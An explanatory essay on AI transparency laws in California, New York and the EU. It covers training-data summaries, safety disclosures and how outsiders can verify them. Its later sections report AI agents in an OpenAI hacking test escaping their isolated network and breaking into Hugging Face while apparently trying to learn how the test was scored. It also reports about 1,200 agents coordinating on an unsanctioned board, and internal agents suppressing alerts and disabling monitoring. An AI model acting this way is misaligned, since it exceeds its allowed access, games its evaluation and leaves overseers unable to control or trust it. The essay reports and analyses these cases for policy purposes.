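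The disclosures need only be "high-level", a term the law does not define, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out. One developer might describe its sources as "public websites" and another might list 3,000 sites, and a court would have to decide whether the first answer was enough. Shen and colleagues trace the wording to lobbying. Committees replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" after companies raised concerns about trade secrets, and later changes let developers give the number of data points as a range. The bill still covered AI systems in general in June 2024, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024), but the Senate later narrowed it to generative AI.

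The California Department of Justice, which can probably enforce AB 2013 under the state's unfair competition law, has asked for money to monitor compliance. The funding would not give the department routine access to developers' training data.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of each model's training content by the time they put it on the EU market. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, which supervises these models within the European Commission, gained its enforcement powers a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

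Providers have to use an official template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out field by field. The amount of detail depends on the source:

- For data the provider crawled from the web, it must name its crawlers, say when they collected the data and list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies list fewer.
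- For free public datasets, it must name each one that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of that type, such as text or images, and describe the rest in general terms.
- For data it licensed from rightsholders, it only has to say that it did so and whether the data was text, images, audio or video.
- For other private datasets, it has to give names only if they are already publicly known.
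- For user data and synthetic data, it must name or describe the services and the AI models that produced them.

These thresholds leave out much of what an individual author or artist would want to know. A provider that crawled two million domains would list 200,000 of them. Those would probably account for most of the text, since a few huge sites hold so much of it, but an illustrator's small website would probably not be listed. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about unlisted domains but does not require it.

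The 3 per cent rule allows a provider to leave a large collection of books unnamed. Text size is usually counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A provider that used public text datasets totalling 15 trillion tokens would have to name only those larger than 450 billion. A collection of 200,000 novels, at 130,000 tokens each, comes to 26 billion, so the rules would let the provider include it in a general description of its smaller datasets.

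The two laws contain different parts of verification.

| Part | AB 2013 | EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Register | No | No |
| Template | Twelve topics, no format | Yes |
| Ground truth | The training data, held by the developer | The training data, held by the provider |
| Checker with access | None named | AI Office, which can demand information but does not check individual works |
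| Penalty | Up to $2,500 per violation, under another law | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Burden of proof | On whoever doubts the summary | On whoever doubts the summary |

The European law is much stronger against a missing or half-empty summary. But according to the Commission's notice, the AI Office will supervise the duty without checking whether providers used specific content. Providers must fill in the template accurately and in good faith, and the Office may verify whether they filled it in correctly. Its powers would let it request the crawl records behind a list of domains, but whether it does will depend on policy and staffing. A novelist can't require it to check whether her book was used.

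### The first Californian summaries

Shen and colleagues compared the summaries that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted under AB 2013. OpenAI's short summary lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and states that the company takes steps to reduce the personal information in its datasets. It covers the company's systems together and dates the start of data collection to around 2018, as Popular AI notes, so a reader can't tell which data went into which model.

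Google's summary is just as brief and covers all its generative AI services, from search to YouTube. Google is more candid in one respect, acknowledging that the datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic's summary is the most detailed of the three. Anthropic tries to address every topic in the law and explains some of how it acquired and processed its data.

Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. This seems right, but it isn't evidence that the companies broke the law. The statement that datasets "may include" copyrighted material is true of nearly any large collection of web pages, since writing is copyrighted from the moment it is written. It would be more useful for a company to disclose which copyrighted works it used and how it obtained them, but AB 2013 arguably doesn't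 require that.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. It posted a summary anyway, describing its data in broad groups such as public internet data and material from third parties.

According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, xAI argues that California's AI disclosure law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, destroys the value of the company's trade secrets, and is too vague to follow. Weld (2026) reported in *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* that xAI also complained that the state had not properly told the court whether it planned to enforce the law.

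In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He treated the summaries as commercial speech, so California had to show that it had a substantial interest and that the law was no broader than that interest needed. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech but did not find it likely, according to extracts from the order published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). He also found that the law was probably not too vague.

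xAI appealed. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. At the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Nine days earlier the same court had accepted that companies could be made to publish their own operational emissions but not, probably, estimates of their suppliers'. Training data is closer to the first kind of fact, since a developer knows what it collected, which should help California.

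The state's defence may make AB 2013 harder to enforce even if it wins. Its lawyers argue that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a trade secret it would have to reveal. If the court upholds the law for that reason, the attorney general will find it harder to argue later that a vague summary is illegal. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if xAI wins on broad free-speech grounds, many other disclosure laws could be struck down along with AB 2013, including ones outside AI. A lawyer who filed a brief supporting California told Transformer that the courts would probably favour the state. Defenders of free speech are on both sides of the case, and the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in favour of the law (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

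### The European summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has been looking for and grading summaries published under the EU law. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the template into 242 questions, such as separate ones on whether the provider has given its name and its contact details. An evaluator scores each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and gives important questions more weight. A second person checks the scores.

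The averages produce two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find and understand the summary). Optional fields are graded as if they were mandatory, so a provider that fills in only the mandatory fields cannot get full marks. A low grade therefore does not prove that a company has broken the law.

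| Date in 2026 | Summaries found | Summaries graded | Models that appeared to lack one |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August | 39 | 38 | 20 |
| 2 December | 80 | 64 | 46 |

The five summaries found in January included a Microsoft document that followed the template's structure but didn't carry its title. Searches found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The duty to publish had been in force for five months by then, but nobody could be fined for ignoring it. By August the Commission could impose fines, and most of those companies had published summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found only one summary from a Chinese developer that month, but several more had published by December. The prospect of fines probably explains much of the rise, though developers had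 also released more models.

The number of missing summaries also rose. The December list in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has 46, of which Google accounts for 14. The lab calls this list preliminary. A provider may use one summary for several models if the content is identical, and some models may build on others. OpenAI, for instance, published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and outsiders can't tell whether the law required a second one. There is no official register, so the lab also had to find the summaries itself, sometimes by following several links or by accident. As a remedy, the lab proposes a central portal run by the AI Office in *Recommendations* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

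The best grades went mostly to small or publicly supported projects such as Pleias, a French company, and Apertus, a Swiss national project. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. In August the lab reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template requires a list. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of web pages, but did not say which version. Some wrote that they "may use" a method of filtering out illegal content, without saying whether they had.

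The AI Office can identify omissions such as a missing domain list just by reading the summary. According to the lab, the news site Euractiv has reported that the Office is investigating compliance. If the Office starts with fields that providers left empty, it can bring cases without examining any training data.

The lab sees only the documents, so its "correct" answers may not be true. If a provider says it used no crawlers, the questions about crawling don't apply and the evaluator leaves them out of the score. Bria AI reported training only on licensed data, which the template lets it describe briefly, and earned a B+ and an A. Bria may be truthful, but a company that falsely gave the same answers would have received the same grades.

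### Testing a summary from outside

Anyone checking a summary has to ask whether the developer used the sources it lists, which Shen and colleagues call precision, and whether it left any out, which they call recall. If a developer trained its model on 60 sources and lists 50 of them, a skilled outsider might confirm all 50 and still know nothing about the other ten. To find one of those, the outsider would have to suspect that particular source and have a copy to test.

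Developers have little reason to list sources they didn't use, so the main risk is that they omit sources they did use. Outsiders can test in several ways whether a model was trained on a given text, but only some of these tests can help show that a list is complete.

#### Extracting memorised text

The most direct test of whether a model was trained on a text is to give it the opening of a passage and see whether it continues word for word. If it reproduces a long and distinctive passage, chance is a poor explanation. Even a model with a one-in-two chance of choosing the right word at each step would get 50 in a row right only about once in a thousand trillion attempts.

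In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced other text, some of it memorised from its training data. With about $200 of queries, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, which they identified by comparing the output with a very large collection of web text they had assembled.

Failing to get a model to recite a book proves very little about whether it was trained on the book, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, and developers train their models not to. Success doesn't always identify the source either, because the model may have learned a novel's famous paragraph from reviews that quote it. Shen and colleagues also cite work showing that a model can piece a passage together from fragments even after its developer has removed every matching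 run of words from the data.

#### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. A model tends to give a higher probability to each next word in a text it has seen. The tester measures this probability for the novelist's book and for similar books that the developer did not use. If the novelist's book scores well above the others, the developer probably trained on it.

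Even a low rate of wrong flags can produce many false accusations when most of the tested texts were not in the training data. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 books, of which the developer used 500. The test detects 30 per cent of the used books and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It flags 150 books correctly and 95 wrongly, so nearly two in five accusations are false. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, about three in four accusations would be false.

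The tester also has to know the rate of false alarms, which is hard to measure. Measuring it requires books that the developer certainly didn't use but that otherwise resemble the ones in question. Books published after the model came out can't have been used, but they mention newer events and use newer expressions, so a test may only be separating old books from new ones. Researchers found this flaw in popular benchmarks for these tests. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tried several methods on language models whose training data is public, and most of the methods did barely better than guessing.

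Testing many texts at once gives stronger evidence than testing one. If a test flags 50 per cent of newspaper articles that were not used in training and 52 per cent of those that were, its result for a single article is almost worthless. For an archive of 10,000 articles, the expected random variation is about half a percentage point, so an excess of two points would be strong evidence of use, provided that the 50 per cent estimate is accurate. Large publishers therefore have a much better chance of proving their case than individual authors do.

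#### Planted markers

An author can avoid having to find comparable texts by planting a marker, called a canary, in new work before publishing it. She generates 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random and puts it on her website, keeping the other 999 unpublished. When the next model comes out, she measures the probability it assigns to each string. If the model hadn't trained on her site, the planted string would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

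This gives her a known false-alarm rate, which membership inference normally lacks. But the method doesn't work for anything she has already published. A marker that appears only once may leave no measurable trace, and a developer that removes gibberish from its data may delete the string but keep the story. If another site copied her page, the marker would show that the developer used her text but not where it got it.

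Developers can use a related method on each other. Some can add a faint statistical pattern, called a watermark, to the text their models produce, and a competitor's model trained on that text may pick up the pattern. The watermark could expose a company that didn't disclose using a rival's model to generate synthetic training data.

#### Inspection by court order

A lawsuit can give outsiders access to the data itself. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, which authors filed in 2023, a federal court let the authors' side inspect OpenAI's training data. An inspector with the files can search for a sentence from a novel and read the text around it.

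An inspector who searches training data for a lawsuit has to decide what counts as a match. A search for exact wording misses paraphrases, translations and copies with scanning errors. The search also covers only the files that the developer hands over and only works whose owners are in the case. Courts usually keep what inspectors see confidential, so the public may never learn how much the published summary differed from the data.

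#### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography might one day let a developer prove that its list of training data is complete without publishing the data. Before training, the developer would publish a short fingerprint computed from the whole dataset. Changing even one comma in the data would produce a different fingerprint. After training, the developer would publish a mathematical proof that every step of training used only data matching the fingerprint, and anyone could check the proof.

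Such a proof would show that nothing outside the fingerprinted dataset went into that training run, but not what the dataset contained. Checking the contents would require either that an auditor see the data or that the developer answer queries about it in a way outsiders could verify. A pirated novel might also influence a model indirectly, through synthetic data written by an earlier model that trained on it.

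These proofs currently take too much computation for the largest models, and researchers have found ways to defeat one early version. A possible substitute is to train on special hardware that seals the data and certifies which program processed it. Another obstacle is that fingerprints match only exact copies. Two copies of a novel that differ by one comma have unrelated fingerprints, so a novelist can't use her own copy to check whether the developer had a slightly different one.

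Some of the twelve Californian topics, and some facts that campaigners want to add, leave no trace in a model. No query can reveal whether people consented to the use of their data or how much a company paid the workers who labelled it. For these facts, Shen and colleagues expect regulators to depend on complaints from workers, suppliers and data owners.

### Three gaps in the current laws

Shen and colleagues use these difficulties to identify three weaknesses in data transparency laws. One, the specification gap, is a mismatch between a law's purpose and the information it demands. Someone who wants to know whether a developer used her photographs needs an answer about those photographs, but neither AB 2013 nor the EU template gives her a right to one. Shen and colleagues call this kind of answer membership access and find that no current policy requires it. A regulator that wanted to know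 whether the data represented all parts of society would need at least a random sample of it.

The enforcement gap is that no one can ensure that companies publish the information and that it is true, a problem American nutrition labels share. Shen and colleagues point out that government agencies have few AI experts, whereas the food agencies employ many scientists and still can't check most labels. They recommend that lawmakers name one agency, give it enough money, and require unverifiable statements only if they also create a way to verify them. Taken literally, the last recommendation would rule out several of AB 2013's topics for now.

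The impact gap would remain even if the summaries were complete and accurate. A writer who objects to a chatbot because its developer used copyrighted novels needs another one to switch to, but perhaps every model that writes well has trained on copyrighted text. Most people will also never read a list of thousands of datasets. Shen and colleagues therefore want laws to serve journalists, researchers and charities that can interpret the lists for others, as the Dublin lab has begun to do.

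They also expect companies to comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. After American law required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products began to list it, since a company runs little risk by declaring too much. A statement such as "Datasets may include copyrighted material" works similarly. It protects the developer against a charge of concealment but gives an author no reason to believe that her own work is included.

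### Why candour is expensive

An honest list of sources may invite very large copyright claims. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The judge had already held that training on books was lawful but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Liability in that case therefore depended on where the company got the books, which is the first topic on California's list.

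At the same rate, a developer that revealed 10,000 pirated novels could face claims of $30 million. The unfair competition law's $2,500 penalty for leaving them out would have to apply 12,000 times to match that, even if detection were certain. Private plaintiffs can't make up the difference. Shen and colleagues explain that they can't collect civil penalties under that law and must show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, not merely because of the copying. A publisher with evidence of copying would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

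Vague disclosures do not prevent lawsuits. In November 2026 two publishers and a group of authors filed three suits alleging that xAI had trained Grok on pirated books, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. Still, a general reference to third-party material is much less useful to plaintiffs than a list of titles.

The European fine is large enough to change this calculation, since 3 per cent of a big company's turnover would far exceed $30 million. But it applies to failing to complete the template properly, and the template doesn't require a list of books. A provider can comply by describing its smaller datasets in a sentence, without giving authors anything to use in court.

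The problem would shrink if courts or legislatures settled that training is lawful whatever the source of the data, since developers would then risk little by being candid. Disclosure would also be much less useful to authors, who would have no claim to bring. Shen and colleagues note that transparency would not protect creators if training on their work is fair use. Where the law favours copyright holders, therefore, they have the most to gain from disclosure and developers have the strongest reason to avoid it.

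### Presuming that a work was used

Some European politicians want to reverse the burden of proof. Under a bill introduced by the French senator Laure Darcos and colleagues in December 2025, a court would presume that a developer had used a protected work if something about the model's development or output made this plausible. The developer could then prove otherwise. A European Parliament report led by the German member Axel Voss supported a similar presumption against providers that fail to meet their transparency duties.

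Under the French version, an imperfect test could be enough to start a case. A membership test that is wrong two times in five would be poor proof of copying, but it might make copying plausible, and the developer could clear itself by searching its data. Under the Parliament's version, a full and honest summary would protect the provider from the presumption, which would finally give it a reason to be candid. That reason would be weaker if a completed template were enough to meet the duty, because the provider could still hide the 200,000 novels in a general description.

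The developer holds the evidence and would have to produce it, as importers do under the import ban on goods from Xinjiang. Proving that a novel was not in the training data is harder than proving where a shirt's cotton came from, because the developer has to show that the files it searched were all the files it used. A fingerprint of those files, published before training, would help. Without one, the court would have to rely on the developer's records and on staff who know how the company trained the model.

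Opponents can reasonably object that a presumption would be hardest on companies that never had the records. A small firm that adapts someone else's open model may not know what data the original developer used, and the EU template requires the firm to describe only the data it added. If the presumption applied to the whole model, the firm could lose a case over a book without knowing whether the developer had used it. Legislators could avoid this by applying the presumption only to the company that did the original training, but for many open models that company may be outside the EU and slow to answer a European court.

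## AI safety disclosures and who checks them

A training-data summary describes files the developer already holds. Safety disclosures are broader, because a developer may have to report its plans to limit dangers, its test results and anything that went wrong.

### Promises, test results and incidents

Suppose a developer publishes a policy that outside biologists will examine, before release, any model that might help someone make a biological weapon. California's law calls a document of such procedural promises a frontier AI framework. To find out whether the developer kept this promise, a checker needs the biologists' contract, the dates of their work and the messages in which managers approved the release, all of which the developer holds. A broken promise will usually stay hidden unless an employee reveals it or the company's own publications contradict each other.

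A developer releasing a model might report that it answered 31 of 100 hard virology questions correctly, and that the developer would have treated a score of 50 as dangerous. An outsider with the same model, questions and settings can repeat the test. The settings matter because the model might score 55 if the tester lets it search the web or reason for longer. An outsider who also gets 31 has confirmed the number, but still has to judge whether the questions measure the danger and whether 50 is a sensible limit.

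If a model breaks into someone else's computers during a test, the victim's own logs are evidence outside the developer's control. But if the model only switches off monitoring software inside the company, nobody outside has any reason to suspect it. An outsider may therefore be able to confirm the incidents a company reports without learning how many it left out.

### What California requires

California's legislature created the first American duties of this kind in *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A machine that performed a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million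 in the previous year:

- A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it then does, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
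- When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and says how far outsiders took part in them.
- It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company. The default interval is three months, but the company can propose another reasonable schedule.
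- It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a basic report on each model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

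SB 53 does not set a minimum safety level for models. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers only have to describe whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. However, a large developer must keep the promises in its framework. This requirement makes SB 53 stronger than Britain's modern slavery law, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

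SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can therefore ask for the original, but an ordinary reader can't tell whether a redaction was justified.

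The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than half an hour.

The act protects employees from retaliation when they report a serious danger or a breach of the act, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. An engineer who runs training jobs and notices a problem may not be covered, and a contractor may not be either. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a violation of the law, but much of what worries people about AI is legal.

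### The missing audit

SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check its disclosures. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and show the attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

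Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *Gap Analysis* (2026) points out that the law has no dedicated regulator. The Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with earthquakes and wildfires, receives the reports.

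Supporters see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe a division of labour in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies verify the disclosures. They acknowledge that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. For now, disclosure is much further along than verification.

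### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature brought it closer to California's law. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, finds the two laws now very similar in scope and substance. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. An earlier version of the act would have required audits, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

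In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

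Signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. They also agree to use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search and find nobody suitable. They must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, including versions with few safeguards. Signatories to the chapter therefore commit to better checking than either American law requires, but outside readers learn less.

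| Part of verification | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | No | Developers file with the new office | Providers notify the Commission |
| Template | Required topics, no format | Required topics, no format | Detailed list of contents |
| Ground truth | Models and records, held by the developer | Models and records, held by the developer | Models and records, held by the provider |
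| Checker with access | None with routine access | None with routine access | AI Office can test models; outside evaluators in most cases |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Protected insiders | Employees who work on safety risks | General employment law only | EU whistleblower rules |

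### What outsiders have caught so far

Before any of these laws applied, companies broke safety promises without legal consequences. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking a commitment companies had made at a summit in Seoul. Anyone could see that the report was missing, much as anyone can see when a company has not published a modern slavery statement.

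The first accusation under SB 53 was harder to settle. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber skills "high", and the group argued that this rating called for safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI believes it complied. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work on its own over long periods.

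The Midas Project found the alleged breach by comparing two published documents, the framework and the model's safety report. Australian campaigners did the same with companies' modern slavery promises. The method worked here only because OpenAI's framework was fairly specific. But nobody outside OpenAI could determine whether the model could work on its own for long enough, since the company's answer rested on indirect tests it had run itself. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53.

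A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. KQED reports that in 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if certain danger levels were near. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain such a change, but doesn't require anyone to approve it.

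### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and confined them to a part of its network that was meant to be isolated. The models still reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

| Account | What it added |
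|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Someone had attacked its systems with more than 17,000 automated actions |
| OpenAI, 21 July | The attackers were its own models, which seemed to be looking for the answers to their test |
| METR, August | About 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack |
| California's attorney general, November | OpenAI had allegedly missed earlier warning signs, and had lost control of agents more than 80 times |

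According to KQED, Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion into its systems days before the developer, OpenAI, connected it to its own testing.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers as OpenAI had first suggested. OpenAI's early account may have been an honest mistake, since the company published it while still investigating. But the correction matters for preventing another escape, because hiding the answers more carefully would not remove the motive METR found.

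SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The state said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke that behaviour. A break-in at another company that causes no deaths or injuries and less than $1 billion of damage can therefore go unreported.

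The fourth kind may soon matter more. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Whether that counts as the fourth kind depends on how deceptive and dangerous the behaviour was, and the company makes the first judgement. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI filed one. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary, which should at least show how many reports it receives.

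Only a few companies have admitted to escapes. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar ones within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Readers cannot tell whether other developers had none or kept quiet.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but not an escape confined to OpenAI's own computers. The change would also benefit OpenAI commercially, because it would require all large developers, including competitors, to disclose the kind of incident OpenAI has already admitted.

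### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its first page. The state's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the other law lets public officials ask a court to stop a public nuisance. The first page doesn't mention SB 53, although the unfair competition law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice.

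Much of the case concerns OpenAI's public assurances that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. The complaint alleges that these assurances were misleading, that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It also describes similar attacks that OpenAI and others have since identified, including attacks on code databases, a foreign government's health data and OpenAI's own systems.

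These are allegations, and OpenAI has not yet answered them in court. Its spokesman said that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that the suit singles it out over something every major lab has found, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The count of more than 80 incidents is stronger evidence than most of the complaint, because the attorney general attributes it to OpenAI's own admission to his office. But it doesn't show how serious the incidents were, and some may have been trivial.

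The complaint also shows that a legal right to information may achieve little. Attorney General Bonta issued subpoenas, and says that OpenAI replied with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The lawsuit gives the state another chance to obtain the records, under a judge's supervision. It could also lead to larger remedies than SB 53 provides, since Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging.

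A group of 15 states is also seeking information about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The commission asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Neither company faces federal charges over what it published.

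All of these investigations began after an incident became public, and they use powers that existed long before AI companies published safety frameworks. They give companies a reason not to lie about safety, but they do little to uncover false statements that nobody already suspects.

### Who can check now

METR and Britain's AI Security Institute do the most outside testing of the strongest models. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It therefore avoids the conflict of interest of an auditor paid by its client, but it still depends on the companies for access. METR usually works under confidentiality agreements. It disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before publication.

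As a government body, the AI Security Institute has public money and staff with security clearance, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Companies cooperate because they want the expertise and goodwill, and they could stop.

The institute's recent tests provide outside evidence about one of OpenAI's risk ratings. OpenAI had rated the cyber skills of its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical", and Fortune (2026) reports that this led it to pause some internal work until it had stronger security controls. The institute then tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor on its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, which the institute says supports OpenAI's rating. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave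 the models extra access at the start, so the test does not show that they would succeed against a well-defended company.

In that case the checker agreed with a company that had reported bad news about itself. A company that claims its model is safe has less reason to invite outside testing and more reason to limit the testers' time and access.

Companies also commission reviews of their own procedures. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that about once a year a third party would assess whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. This is useful because the reviewer can read internal records that METR would rarely see. But the company chooses the reviewer, sets the question and decides how much to publish.

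Insiders see more than any visiting evaluator. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that he had worked there on the problem of models becoming able to break through the systems they run on, and that he left partly because the problem was so difficult. But until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

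### Unreleased models and models that recognise tests

One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was not available to the public. Most safety disclosure happens at release, so the public may learn about a model's dangers months after the company's engineers started working with it. SB 53 tries to fill this gap with risk summaries, but these go to the Office of Emergency Services, not the public. The office receives a summary of the company's own assessment and has no right to test the model.

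A company that keeps its best model for internal use may never have to publish a transparency report on it. Europe's disclosure duties apply to models that a company places on the market, so a model it uses only for its own research may fall outside them. Responsible companies are more likely to hold back models that seem dangerous, so outsiders hear less about those models.

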